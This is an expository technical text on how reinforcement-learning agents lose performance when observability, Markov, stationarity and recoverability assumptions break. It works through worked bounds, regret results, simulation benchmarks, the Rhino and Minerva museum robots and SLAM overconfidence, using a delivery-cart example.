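A model with correct rewards and a transition error of 0.01 has moved half a percentage point of probability from one outcome to another, and most engineers would call it accurate. With a discount factor of 0.99, the most the agent can earn is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, and the bound on the resulting error is 0.99 × 0.01 / (2 × 0.01²) = 49.5. With a discount factor of 0.9, the same model has an error of at most 0.45 out of 10. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the transition term grows with the square of 1/(1 − γ), the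 effective number of steps the agent looks ahead. At a discount factor of 0.99, a reward error of 0.01 would add at most 1 to the bound.

Errors compound because one wrong step can affect the rest of the task. Lobel and Parr's worst case has two states, one that gives a reward of 1 per step and one that gives nothing. In one version of the world, the agent stays in its starting state forever. In the other, each step has a 0.5 per cent chance of moving the agent permanently from the rewarding state to the other one, so the chance that it has moved after 100 steps is 39 per cent. If the model describes the first version but the agent is in the second, the agent expects a total reward of 100 and gets 66.9 on average.

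That gap of 33.1 is also the largest possible. Lobel and Parr prove a bound that no analysis can improve:

> |V(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))

The standard form gives 49.5 because its proof adds a new error at every step, even in cases where the prediction has already gone wrong. The excess grows with the horizon. At a discount factor of 0.999, the agent can earn at most 1,000, but the standard bound is 4,995 and the tight bound is 833. For very small errors the two bounds agree, and *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that further gains must come from how designers train the model, not from sharper analysis.

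Even the tight bound can be far above the loss in a particular system. It applies the largest error in any state to every step, as if the cart were always at its worst crossing. It also allows for every error having permanent effects. If the agent in the two-state example could recover after one step, it would lose about 0.5 instead of 33.1.

Planning with the wrong model can double the effect of the model's errors, because the model may undervalue the best policy and overvalue the one the agent picks. The bound on the agent's loss is the sum of both errors, which is 66.2 in the worked case. A planner also tends to find overvalued policies, since it picks whichever policy scores highest in the model.

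The lemma applies directly to the cart near the new school. A shift in probability from 10 to 30 per cent is an L1 error of 0.4. At a discount factor of 0.99, the tight bound on the error in value is then 95 out of a possible 100, which rules out almost nothing. Hidden state is harder to fit into the lemma because the lemma compares two models of the same fully described states, so a cart that leaves the van out of its state needs a different analysis.

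### States that look alike

*Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) shows how much an agent can lose when it confuses just two states. Its example has two actions, A and B, and two states that produce the same observation. A is the right action in one state and B in the other. The right action gives a reward of R and moves the agent to the other state. The wrong action gives −R and leaves the agent where it is.

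An agent that can see the state earns R at every step, for a total of R/(1 − γ). A memoryless agent that does not randomize must choose A forever or B forever. At best, its first action is right, but that action moves it to the state where the same choice is wrong. It stays there and loses R at every step. The difference between the two agents' totals is 2γR/(1 − γ).

With R = 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the agent that sees the state earns 100 and the best fixed choice earns −98. Singh and colleagues describe the loss as arbitrarily high because R can be arbitrarily large. Increasing R also raises what the agent could have earned, so it is more informative to compare the loss with the range between the best and worst possible totals. Here the loss is 198 of 200 points. Singh and colleagues conclude that there is no reason to hope that performance degrades gracefully as a problem departs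 from the Markov property.

An agent that chooses between A and B by coin flip at every step does better, averaging zero. An agent that alternates between A and B does almost perfectly. If it starts out of phase, it loses R once and then earns R at every step after that, for a total of 98. It only has to remember its own last action, so one bit of memory is enough to overcome the hidden state in this example.

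More training doesn't help the memoryless agent, because the information it needs isn't in the observation. Singh and colleagues also show how standard learning methods assign wrong values. Suppose two streets lead to junctions that look identical, and only one junction reliably leads to a reward. A method that updates each value from the next observation alone will value both streets equally, because both lead to the same observation. If the reward were a hazard instead, the cart would learn the same blended estimate for the safe street and the dangerous one. Singh and colleagues also found that the learned values depend on how the agent behaved during training, which is not true in a fully observed problem.

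The two-state puzzle is an extreme case, since confusing the states makes the agent wrong at almost every step. Many states that look alike require the same action, so confusing them does no harm. For the cart, the confusion is dangerous when it saw a child walk behind the van three seconds ago and now sees an empty road. A memoryless cart acts as it would on any other road that looks empty.

### Learning while the rules change

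An agent that learns while acting can correct an outdated model, but it loses reward until it does. Theorists measure this loss as *regret*, which is the total reward of an imaginary agent that always takes the best current action minus the total reward of the real agent. They usually begin with the *multi-armed bandit*, a problem with a single state in which the agent repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown average payouts.

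Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, limit how much the world may change with a *variation budget*. At each round they take the largest change in any machine's average payout, and the sum of these changes over all T rounds may not exceed the budget V. One large jump and many small drifts can use up the same budget. With K machines, they prove that every learning method has a worst-case regret of at least about

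> (K V)^(1/3) × T^(2/3)

When payouts never change, good methods have a regret of about √T over T rounds. For a million rounds, leaving constants aside, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000.

The rate comes from changes that are just too small to notice in time. Suppose one machine pays 0.51 on average and the others pay 0.50. Detecting a difference of 0.01 takes about 1/0.01² = 10,000 tries. If the identity of the better machine changes every 10,000 rounds, the agent is only beginning to identify it when the next change comes. The agent loses about 0.01 per round, or about 10,000 over a million rounds. Those rounds contain 100 periods, so the changes add up to only 100 × 0.01 = 1, and a budget of 1 is enough to cause this much loss. If the budget grows in proportion to T, so does the regret, and the average loss per round does not shrink toward zero.

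Besbes and colleagues describe the agent's problem as a tension between remembering and forgetting. Old observations reduce random error, but some are out of date because the environment has changed. Their method discards all observations at fixed intervals, and its regret matches the lower bound up to a small factor. Wei and Srivastava (2021), in *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits*, prove the same order of regret for periodic resets, a sliding window of recent observations, and gradual discounting of old ones.

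The same rate holds for problems with many states. *Model-Free Non-Stationary RL* (2020) presents RestartQ-UCB, which also restarts on a schedule, and its regret grows as T^(2/3), close to a proven lower limit. But according to *Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020), the regret of an agent that does not allow for change can grow in proportion to T even when the total change is only of order 1/√T, or about 0.001 over a million steps. The error spreads through each episode because a shift at one step distorts the estimates for the steps before it.

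Restarting makes an agent try every action again, which can reveal changes in the actions it wasn't using. Zhang (2026), in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits*, shows that being unable to see these changes loses reward even when rewards have no random noise. An inferior action can become the best without any change in the reward of the current one, so the agent has to keep trying the alternatives. With four actions, a million rounds and a variation budget of 1, the unavoidable loss is of the order of √(4 × 10⁶) = 2,000.

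Papadimitriou and Peng suggested that restarting may also be preferable for computational reasons, because repairing an old solution can take almost as long as solving the problem again. *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2024) cites that result as the reason for concentrating on methods that restart. This argument depends on the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH), but the other reasons to restart, the age of the data and the need to retry old actions, do not.

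RestartQ-UCB restarts on schedule whether or not anything has changed, and each full restart discards knowledge that is still correct. In *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Nonaka, Ambrozak and colleagues (2025) found a large gap between the algorithm's theoretical guarantee and its performance in simulation. They tried raising each old estimate only as far as the variation budget allowed, restarting only when recent reward had fallen, and resetting only some of the estimates. These changes cut regret by 74 per cent in randomly generated problems and by up to 91 per cent in a problem designed to be hard to explore.

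A full restart would also make a physical machine relearn which actions are dangerous. To encourage exploration, RestartQ-UCB resets the estimated value of every action to the highest possible value at each restart. A cart that did this would rate driving through an occupied crossing as highly as stopping.

### Mistakes that cannot be undone

Learning by trial and error makes sense if the agent can recover from every error. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) call an MDP *ergodic* if some policy can take the agent from any state to any other, a property other theorists call *communicating*. They write that researchers present this condition as a harmless technicality, although it rarely holds in interesting practical problems. Their example is a robot helicopter, which cannot recover on its own after a crash.

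The condition appears in regret bounds through the *diameter* D, the time the fastest policy takes to get between the two states that are farthest apart. *Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning* (2017) states that an MDP is communicating exactly when D is finite. In *Improved Analysis of UCRL2 with Empirical Bernstein Inequality*, Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2020) prove that a well-known exploration algorithm has regret of at most about √(DΓSAT), where Γ is the largest number of states that can follow any one action.

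With 20 states, any of which can follow any other, 3 actions, a million steps and a D of 100, the formula bounds regret at about 350,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. The most regret possible is a million. If a crashed cart spends two days in a workshop before it can drive again, then at ten decisions a second D is about 1.7 million. The bound becomes 46 million, which guarantees nothing because it is above the maximum. If the cart can't be repaired, D is infinite.

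No algorithm can remove the difficulty entirely. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) describes an agent that can earn 1/2 per step where it is and might earn 1 per step elsewhere. The agent doesn't know whether each attempt to reach the better place has a small probability ε of success or no chance at all. No number of failed attempts can show that the place is unreachable, because ε could always be smaller. The paper proves that an efficient learner without prior knowledge cannot achieve the slow, logarithmic growth in regret that is possible when the diameter D is finite, meaning that every state can be reached from every other.

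*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) uses an even simpler example, called the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing distinguishes them beforehand. The agent can't ignore an untried action, but it can't safely try it either. The paper shows that an agent can learn safely if it can ask a mentor and apply the answers to similar situations.

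Some definitions of regret hide the problem. Plaut and colleagues describe results that compare the agent only with the best it could do from its current state. Once an agent has entered Hell, every action is equally bad, so it has no further regret, and a wrecked cart counts as performing optimally.

Exploration algorithms make irreversible mistakes more likely because they favour actions the agent has not tried. R-max, for example, gives every action whose results are not yet well known a bonus equal to the highest possible reward. The cart's least familiar actions include entering a blind crossing at full speed.

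Moldovan and Abbeel tested the effect with a simulated Mars rover on a real terrain map of 2 by 1 kilometres. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but could climb only 5 degrees, so it could enter craters that it could not leave. Their method allows only policies that keep a chosen probability, the safety level, of being able to return home. Finding out whether such a policy exists is NP-hard, so they impose a stricter condition that a program can check quickly. They measured how much each rover reduced the uncertainty in its map over 15,000 steps:

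| Exploration method | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| Ordinary exploration | 3,214 |
| Safety level 98% | 7,680 |
| Safety level 90% | 12,660 |
| Safety level 70% | 35,975 |

The ordinary explorer soon got stuck in a crater, so caution improved exploration. However, a cautious explorer learned less under the strictest setting than under looser ones. These results come from one map, but Moldovan and Abbeel also found that the safety constraint increased the area explored in randomly generated grid worlds.

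They also tried applying the 98 per cent level to the rover's average prediction of the terrain, but this did as badly as ordinary exploration. A door that is equally likely to be always open or always locked illustrates why. On average it is open half the time, so a planner that uses the average predicts that it will get through after a few tries, but half of such doors never open. The cart made the same mistake when it treated two looks past one van as independent.

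### Average loss and rare, severe loss

The cart that assumes full observability correctly judges whether the crossing is clear in 970 of 1,000 approaches. In each of the other 30, it misses a person who is there. If the cart moves to a quieter district, where a person is at the crossing in one of every 1,000 approaches, its accuracy rises from 97 to 99.97 per cent, but it still misses 30 per cent of the people.

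The same thing can happen when a program learns a model from data, because training usually reduces the average error over the recorded situations. If dangerous situations are one in 1,000 records, a model that gets every one of them wrong may have an average error of only 0.001. The standard simulation lemma avoids this problem by using the largest error in any state, but nobody can measure that directly in a system with billions of states. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* gives a second version that uses the error under the policy that collected the data, plus a term for the difference between that policy and the new one. A model trained on cautious human drivers may be accurate for their driving but inaccurate for a planner that takes blind crossings faster.

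Regret has a similar weakness. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) notes that an agent can make any number of harmful mistakes and still meet the usual goal, which is for the average regret per step to approach zero. Suppose a cart makes T crossings with a collision probability of 1/√T at each. The average regret approaches zero as T grows. But over 10,000 crossings the probability is 1 per cent each time, so the expected number of collisions is 100. Plaut and colleagues therefore study the probability of catastrophe over the whole run.

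Most regret bounds assume rewards between 0 and 1, and they limit the total reward lost without distinguishing serious failures from minor ones. If a collision earns 0 and a smooth delivery earns 1, a regret of 10,000 over a million decisions could come from 10,000 collisions or from a million slight delays that each lose 0.01 of reward.

### What the theory can predict

An engineer can test the assumptions about the crossing before anyone gets hurt. If the camera misses a pedestrian on 30 per cent of looks, the true risk after two clear looks is 1.0 per cent when the errors are independent and 3.2 per cent when they share a cause. The engineer can place a dummy at the crossing 200 times and count how often both looks miss it. Independent errors would produce about 18 double misses, and a shared obstruction about 60. The engineer can also detect a change in the number of pedestrians from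 the cart's own records. The camera reports someone on 7 per cent of first looks when people are there on 10 per cent of approaches, and on 21 per cent when people are there on 30 per cent.

We can also predict which repairs will fail. Raising the collision penalty won't help a cart that estimates the risk of collision as zero, and more training won't help a memoryless agent distinguish two states that look the same. A guarantee that holds only if the agent can always return to every state doesn't cover a machine that can wreck itself. These predictions follow from the structure of the problem, so we can make them without estimating the error.

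The general bounds are much less useful for predicting how often a particular system will fail. They limit the worst loss over a class of problems, so a large bound doesn't mean that failure is likely. Using them also requires measuring inputs such as the largest model error or the variation budget. A designer who could list every unmodelled obstruction and future change would probably include them in the model.

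Even a theoretically optimal method may offer no protection within a machine's lifetime. Gerogiannis and colleagues studied MASTER, an algorithm that restarts when it detects a change and needs no advance information about how much the world will change. Its regret grows at the best possible rate. But they proved that its tests for change cannot trigger in runs shorter than 1.24 billion steps, which is almost four years for a cart making ten decisions a second. Its regret bound is no better than the worst possible result until 4 × 10¹⁴ steps, or about 1.3 million years at the same rate. In their bandit simulations, methods that used established statistical tests for change consistently did better than MASTER.

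## Simulation experiments that break the assumptions on purpose

Mathematical bounds limit the worst possible loss, but researchers can use a simulator to measure the loss of a particular algorithm. They first train the algorithm on a task in which it sees everything it needs and the rules stay fixed. They then break one assumption by a measured amount, for example by withholding each observation for three steps, and compare the scores. If nothing else changes, a consistent difference in score comes from the broken assumption.

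The result also depends on when the experimenters break the assumption. If they break it after training, they measure how well a finished policy performs under conditions it wasn't trained on. If they break it before training, the agent can adapt, and any remaining loss in performance reflects what the algorithm cannot learn to handle.

### Delays, faulty sensors and changed bodies

*An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) was an early systematic study of this kind. It introduced the Real-World RL suite, which adds adjustable disturbances to standard simulated control tasks. The researchers tested two leading algorithms of the time, D4PG and DMPO, on four tasks: swinging a pole upright on a sliding base, and walking with a two-legged, a four-legged and a humanoid body. They trained each algorithm for 30,000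 episodes with five random seeds.

The experiments delayed observations and actions by up to 20 steps and rewards by up to 100. Scores fell quickly as the delay in observations or actions grew. On most tasks, delaying rewards made no significant difference until the delay reached about 100 steps, although the humanoid's score dropped sooner.

A delayed reward makes learning harder because the algorithm has to determine which earlier action led to it. But the agent still observes the current state, and a trained policy doesn't need rewards to choose its actions.

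A delay in observations or actions breaks the Markov property. Suppose the delivery cart makes ten decisions a second and each command takes 0.3 seconds to reach the brakes. The camera shows a person five metres ahead. The cart is about to brake if its last three commands were "stop", but if they were "drive on", it will keep going for another 0.3 seconds whatever it decides now. The observation is the same in both cases, so the cart needs its past commands to predict what happens next.

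Liotet (2023), in *Delays in Reinforcement Learning*, describes the standard repair, which is to add those commands to the state:

> x = (last observed state, a₁, a₂, …, a_Δ)

Here Δ is the delay in steps, and a₁ to a_Δ are the actions whose effects the agent has not yet observed. Once the state includes these actions, older history doesn't improve the prediction. The same fix works for late observations, and the two delays add together, so the state for a cart with three steps of delay in its camera and three in its brakes must include six actions. If the delay varies, the state must also include the age of each observation.

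Each step of delay multiplies the number of states by the number of actions. With three actions, a delay of three steps gives 27 times as many states, and a delay of 20 steps gives 3.5 billion times as many.

The repair restores the Markov property, but it may not recover all of the lost score. Liotet proves that longer delays lower the best total reward an agent can achieve, except in a deterministic world, where the agent can calculate the present state from its pending actions. Physics simulators are mostly deterministic, and Dulac-Arnold and colleagues describe their agents as naive learners not designed for these difficulties, so much of the loss they measured was probably avoidable.

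They also made individual sensor readings freeze at their last value or drop to zero. Both faults lowered scores significantly, but at low levels frozen readings did less damage. One likely reason is that a frozen reading was correct a moment ago, whereas a zero can be badly wrong. For example, a speed sensor that drops to zero indicates that a moving cart is standing still.

To test stationarity, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues took policies already trained with D4PG and changed the simulated body, for example by lengthening the thigh or altering the friction of the ground. In many cases the policy failed completely. In a separate experiment, they varied the body from episode to episode during training, which engineers also do to prepare policies for real robots. The agents learned more slowly as the range of bodies widened.

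Finally, they applied all these disturbances at once, at three levels. The easy level delayed observations and actions by three steps each and rewards by ten. It also added a little noise, ten meaningless inputs and slight changes to the body, and gave each sensor reading a 1 per cent chance per step of freezing and the same chance of dropping out. Each of these disturbances on its own had left the algorithms close to their best scores. D4PG's average scores under the combination were much lower:

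| Task | No disturbance | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole | 860 | 482 | 175 | 108 |
| Two-legged walker | 983 | 514 | 75 | 60 |
| Four-legged walker | 999 | 788 | 268 | 281 |
| Humanoid | 934 | 103 | 1 | 1 |

DMPO did worse than D4PG at the easy level on all four tasks, and its humanoid score fell from 788 to 1.

Some of this happens simply because the effects add up. Two three-step delays act like one six-step delay, which is the medium setting for a single delay. The four-legged walker has 78 sensor readings, so a 1 per cent dropout rate leaves at least one missing on 54 per cent of steps.

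The combined test can't show which broken assumption did the most damage. Some of the disturbances don't break any of the three assumptions. For instance, random errors in the agent's actions make the results of those actions less predictable, but the problem is still an MDP.

### Sensor errors that persist

Mysore (2026), in *Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning*, concentrated on the Markov property. Mysore added noise to every sensor reading according to a simple rule:

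> noise now = α × previous noise + a new random error

Each error is independent of the last when α is 0, but at 0.9 a sensor that reads too high will probably read too high at the next step. Mysore used six tasks and three algorithms, which gave 16 usable pairs, and ran each pair with ten seeds at each of six values of α, for a total of 960 runs.

In 13 of the 16 pairs, agents trained with α = 0.9 scored significantly lower than agents trained with α = 0. The SAC algorithm's score fell from 8,920 to −42 on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, and the PPO algorithm's score fell from 500 to 53 on CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a sliding base.

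The broken Markov property may not be the main cause of these losses. Mysore points out that raising α also makes the noise stronger. The noise variance is 1/(1 − α²), which is 5.3 times as large at α = 0.9 as at α = 0.

The comparison may have a second problem. According to the formula, the agents with α at 0 should still face independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. For the angle of the CartPole pole, that is about 57 degrees, and an episode ends when the pole tilts by 12 degrees. PPO still earned the maximum score of 500, which suggests that Mysore's "clean" condition had no noise. If so, the experiment compared noisy sensors with perfect ones, and it would need a third group with independent noise of the same strength to isolate the effect of persistence.

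Another of Mysore's experiments is easier to interpret, because hidden information caused the whole loss in score. It hid the two velocities in CartPole and left the positions visible. A memoryless policy then scored 43 instead of 500. A policy that also received the two previous observations scored 500, because an agent can work out velocity from successive positions.

### The Markov violation score

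An engineer can't tell from a low reward alone whether the observations are causing the problem. Mysore therefore designed a score that measures how much history matters in a recorded run. The score ranges from 0 to 1, whereas formal tests of the Markov property give a yes-or-no answer.

The calculation starts with a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees. The forest predicts each next observation from the current observation and action. Two simpler, linear models then try to predict the forest's errors. One uses only the current observation and action, while the other also uses the two previous observations and actions. The score compares their mean squared errors on the last 30 per cent of the recording:

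> score = (error without history − error with history) / error without history

If history reduces the error from 0.50 to 0.29, the score is 0.42. If history doesn't help, the score is 0.

On CartPole, a trained policy produced a score of 0.42 with the velocities hidden and 0 with everything visible. A random policy produced a score of only 0.002 with the velocities hidden, so data from an untrained agent would not have revealed the problem.

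The score was much less reliable for persistent noise. Mysore added the noise to recordings of policies that had trained without it, so a reliable score should have risen with α. It rose in 7 of the 16 pairs, showed no clear trend in one, and fell in the other 8.

Mysore's explanation is that the forest learns the pattern of the noise along with the motion of the system, so its errors no longer contain the signal that the linear models are supposed to find. Mysore expects this mainly in tasks with few sensor readings and very regular motion. But the number of readings can't be the whole explanation, because the score worked on CartPole, which has 4 readings, and moved the wrong way for two of the three algorithms on Hopper, which has 11.

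The noise may be another reason the score falls. Each noise value depends only on the one before it, so the noise sequence is Markov. When the noise is much stronger than the signal, the current reading is mostly noise and predicts the next reading almost as well as a longer history would. If the noise were independent, averaging several past readings would give a better estimate of the true state. The score could therefore fall because history has become less useful for predicting the next reading, even though the readings have become much worse for controlling the machine. Under either explanation, a low score is not evidence that an agent's sensors are good enough.

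### How much memory recovers

If an agent does worse because some information is hidden, giving it memory should recover some of the loss. The simplest way is to *stack* the last few observations into one input. A *recurrent network* instead updates a fixed-size list of numbers at every step, and this list serves as a learned substitute for a belief. A *transformer*, the type of network behind most language models, computes its output from a window of past inputs.

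*Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (Jeen, Bewley and Cullen, 2025) compared agents with and without memory on three simulated bodies. The experiments either added noise to the state or blanked it out on 20 per cent of steps. In five of the six combinations of body and disturbance, agents without memory scored less than half as much as agents that saw the full state. Agents whose memory came from a GRU, a type of recurrent network, did better than the memoryless agents in every case, and on the four-legged body they recovered almost all of the lost score.

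Stacking four observations was less reliable. It helped on two bodies, but on the third it scored lower than using no memory. Transformers also did worse than the GRU, and training collapsed when Jeen and colleagues used them in both halves of their model. *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the modest success of transformers in this field to their lack of recurrence and to computation that grows with the square of the input length. Jeen and colleagues limit their conclusion to models of the size they tested.

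They also studied hidden changes in the body. The agents trained on recordings from bodies with 0.5 and 1.5 times the normal mass and damping. Memoryless agents matched the full-state agents on two of the three bodies at normal values, which lie between the training values, but fell short on all three at double the normal values. The GRU matched or beat every other method without full information, while stacking usually made performance worse. Because the body stayed the same throughout each test, these results don't show how well memory works when a machine keeps wearing out.

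*Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) used a wider range of tasks, including mazes, the game Battleship and control from camera images. Two recurrent methods and a transformer, each run with 30 seeds, all beat a memoryless agent but performed worse than a reference agent with more information.

For Battleship, the reference was the best possible belief-based policy, which uses only the hits and misses that the learning agents also saw. The agents therefore had all the information they needed in their own history, but they did not learn to use it fully. Tao and colleagues left one of the mazes out of the benchmark because it was too difficult.

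The tasks were deliberately chosen so that extra information raised the score, so the results don't show how often memory helps in general. The experiments also showed that an improvement from memory doesn't prove that hidden information was the problem. In several control tasks, recurrent agents with some inputs hidden beat memoryless agents that saw everything. The memoryless agents had no missing information to recover, so the recurrent network must have helped in some other way. A fair test has to use the same type of network for both agents and change only what they see.

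Memory also has a limited range. In *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, Wang, He and Jin (2026) showed agents a single yes-or-no cue, then asked for it after a series of blank observations. A GRU answered correctly every time after delays of up to 128 steps, and a newer recurrent design, the LRU, managed 512. For a cart making ten decisions a second, those delays last about 13 and 51 seconds. Either is long enough to remember a child who walked behind a van three seconds ago, but too short to learn when a school closes. Memory doesn't help if the child was behind the van before the cart arrived, because the cart's sensors never recorded the child.

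Wang and colleagues also tested whether the network's memory needs training. They gave the recurrent part of the network random settings, froze them, and trained only the parts that process its output. Across 18 versions of standard memory tasks, the frozen LRU scored 0.464 and the fully trained one 0.458. When they hid positions or velocities from simulated robots, frozen networks scored 92 to 95 per cent as high as trained ones.

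If a random, untrained memory does nearly as well as a trained one, designers of similar systems cannot cite the hardness theorems as a reason to leave out memory and ignore hidden state. However, some of these tasks are easy. Tao and colleagues note that an agent that can see positions but not velocities needs only a few earlier steps to work out the velocities.

### Test scores and accidents

The researchers invented these disturbances, and some are more realistic than others. Delays do occur in practice, and Liotet cites earlier work that assumed delays of one or two steps for driving and up to 63 for controlling fluid flow. But Dulac-Arnold and colleagues based their easy, medium and hard levels on how well the algorithms coped, rather than on records of faulty machines. Mysore applied the same amount of noise to every reading, which is why the error in the CartPole angle was so large.

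All these experiments measure reward, which is a poor measure of harm. A drop in the walker's score from 983 to 514 could mean that it walks slowly or that it falls over halfway through. A high average score can also hide rare accidents. The Real-World RL suite can count dangerous falls and other breaches of safety limits, but Dulac-Arnold and colleagues left those limits out of their combined test.

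None of these studies measured how often sensors freeze, delays grow or bodies change while machines are in use. An engineer would also need those rates to estimate the number of accidents.

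## Tests on physical robots

In a simulator, researchers can break only the assumptions they have thought of. A physical robot also encounters disturbances that nobody anticipated, such as museum visitors surrounding it or a patch of wet moss. Engineers still make simplifying assumptions when they program these robots, which often work well anyway. When one fails, its sensor recordings can show which assumption caused the failure.

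### Guide robots in crowded museums

In the late 1990s, the wheeled robots Rhino and Minerva gave tours of the Deutsches Museum in Bonn and the National Museum of American History in Washington, respectively. Their sensors could not detect some obstacles, including glass cases, metal bars and staircases. The robots used a map to avoid these, so an error in a robot's estimate of its position could lead to a collision.

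*Localization* is the task of estimating a robot's position from a map and sensor readings. Fox, Burgard and Thrun (2011), in *Markov Localization for Mobile Robots in Dynamic Environments*, describe how the museum robots did it. The program kept a belief over every possible position and heading, and updated it in four steps:

1. When the robot starts in an unknown place, the program gives every position the same probability.
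2. A laser measures the distance to the nearest object in some direction. For each possible position, the program looks up the distance the map predicts and multiplies the position's probability by the chance of getting the actual reading there.
3. The program divides the probabilities by their sum so that they add up to 1.
4. When the wheels turn, the program shifts the whole belief by the measured movement and blurs it slightly, because wheel measurements are imprecise.

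The program then repeats steps 2 to 4. Suppose a corridor has three doors, and only two of them are a metre apart. When the robot senses a door, the belief rises at all three doors. If the robot then moves forward a metre and senses a door again, only one position fits both readings well.

Dividing a 30-by-30-metre hall into 15-centimetre squares, with headings two degrees apart, gives 7.2 million possible robot positions. Computers of the time could not update the probability of every position after each sensor reading. Fox and colleagues therefore calculated the expected distances in advance and concentrated on the likely positions, usually less than 5 per cent of the total.

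The method treats the robot's position as hidden but assumes that nothing else hidden affects the readings. Fox and colleagues call this the Markov assumption or the static world assumption. If it holds, the errors in different readings are independent once the position is known, so every reading counts as new evidence.

Visitors broke this assumption because a group of people blocks many laser beams at once and is often still there at the next scan. The map contains no people, so the program tended to treat them as walls or display cases, and its belief about the robot's position shifted toward places near such objects. The sensor model allowed for an occasional unmapped obstacle, which was enough for a few passers-by but not when visitors blocked more than half of the beams.

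The principled fix is to add each visitor's position to the state. Fox and colleagues said they rejected this as infeasible because the computation grows exponentially with the number of things to track. If each visitor could stand on any of the 40,000 squares, one visitor would raise the number of states from 7.2 million to 290 billion, and ten would raise it to about 10⁵³.

Instead, they tested two ways to discard suspicious readings. The *entropy filter* keeps a reading only if it makes the belief more concentrated, which usually means the reading agrees with the robot's current estimate. The *distance filter* discards a reading if there is a more than 99 per cent probability that it is shorter than the map predicts. For instance, if the map predicts 2.3 metres, a reading of one metre probably came from a person.

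Fox and colleagues compared the methods by replaying Rhino's recorded sensor data. One recording covered two hours in the closed museum and another 4.8 hours at peak times. They counted the robot as lost when its estimated position was more than 45 centimetres off for at least 20 seconds. In a further test, they altered the recordings to simulate someone picking the robot up and putting it down nearby, facing a different way.

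| Measurement | No filter | Entropy filter | Distance filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time lost, closed museum | 1.6% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Time lost, crowded museum | 26.8% | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Time lost, crowded museum with displacements | 39.5% | 72.8% | 7.8% |
| Average recovery time, crowded museum | 269 s | 1,310 s | 235 s |

Without a filter, the robot would have been lost for about 77 minutes of the 4.8 hours, compared with less than four minutes with either filter. But the entropy filter made recovery much slower after a displacement, because when the belief was wrong, it rejected the readings that could have corrected it. The distance filter rejects only readings that are too short, so other evidence can still correct the belief.

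The team had no independent measurement of Rhino's true path, so they averaged the estimates from repeated runs and checked the result by eye. This may favour the methods that contributed to the average, but such a bias is unlikely to explain a difference between 27 per cent and 1 per cent.

A replay gives every method the same readings from real crowds, so the comparison is controlled. But it cannot show what happens when a robot acts on a wrong estimate. Fox and colleagues infer that an unfiltered robot would have had a large number of collisions, but they didn't run one among the visitors.

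Rhino used the entropy filter for six days and travelled more than 18 kilometres with one software-related collision. It hit an obstacle its sensors could not detect when its position error slightly exceeded the 30-centimetre safety margin. The team developed the distance filter after analysing that collision, and Minerva then used it for 13 days and 44 kilometres. Both robots kept the static map throughout. The distance filter itself assumes that unmapped changes make readings shorter. If staff removed a display case, the readings would become longer and the filter would accept them.

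### Too much certainty about position

Rhino received its map in advance. Many robots have to build a map while using it to work out where they are, a problem called *simultaneous localization and mapping* (SLAM). A grid over every possible map would be far too large. The classic method, the *extended Kalman filter*, stores only a best estimate of each quantity and a *covariance*. The covariance is a table of how uncertain the estimates are and how their errors are related.

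A Kalman filter needs equations whose graphs are straight lines, but the equations for distances and angles have curved graphs. The extended Kalman filter replaces each curve with its tangent at the current estimate, which is called *linearization*. This simplification is separate from full observability, the Markov property and stationarity, but it can also make a robot far too certain of its estimates.

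*A Counter Example to the Theory of Simultaneous Localization and Map Building* (Julier and Uhlmann, 2001) proved that this happens even to a parked robot. The robot starts with 5 degrees of uncertainty about its heading and repeatedly measures the distance and direction to a single beacon. These measurements contain no information about which way the robot faces, because they would be identical if someone turned the robot and moved the beacon around it by the same angle. The uncertainty about the heading should therefore stay at 5 degrees.

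The filter reduces its uncertainty about the heading anyway. At the first sighting, it uses the beacon's measured position to calculate how a heading error would shift the beacon on the map. At later sightings, it uses its latest estimate of the beacon's position to calculate how the same error would affect the new measurement. The two effects should cancel exactly, but sensor noise has changed the position estimate in the meantime, so a small remainder is left, which the filter treats as evidence about the heading.

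In Julier and Uhlmann's simulation, the variance of the heading fell below 6 per cent of its initial value, so the reported uncertainty dropped from 5 degrees to about 1.2 degrees. At the beacon's distance of about 120 metres, 5 degrees is 10 metres sideways and 1.2 degrees is 2.5 metres.

Increasing the sensor noise that the filter assumes does not solve the problem, and short tests can miss it. In one simulation, a moving robot's map seemed sound for the first 3,000 time steps but had become inconsistent before step 5,000. Julier and Uhlmann note that most published experiments had reported only the first few hundred steps.

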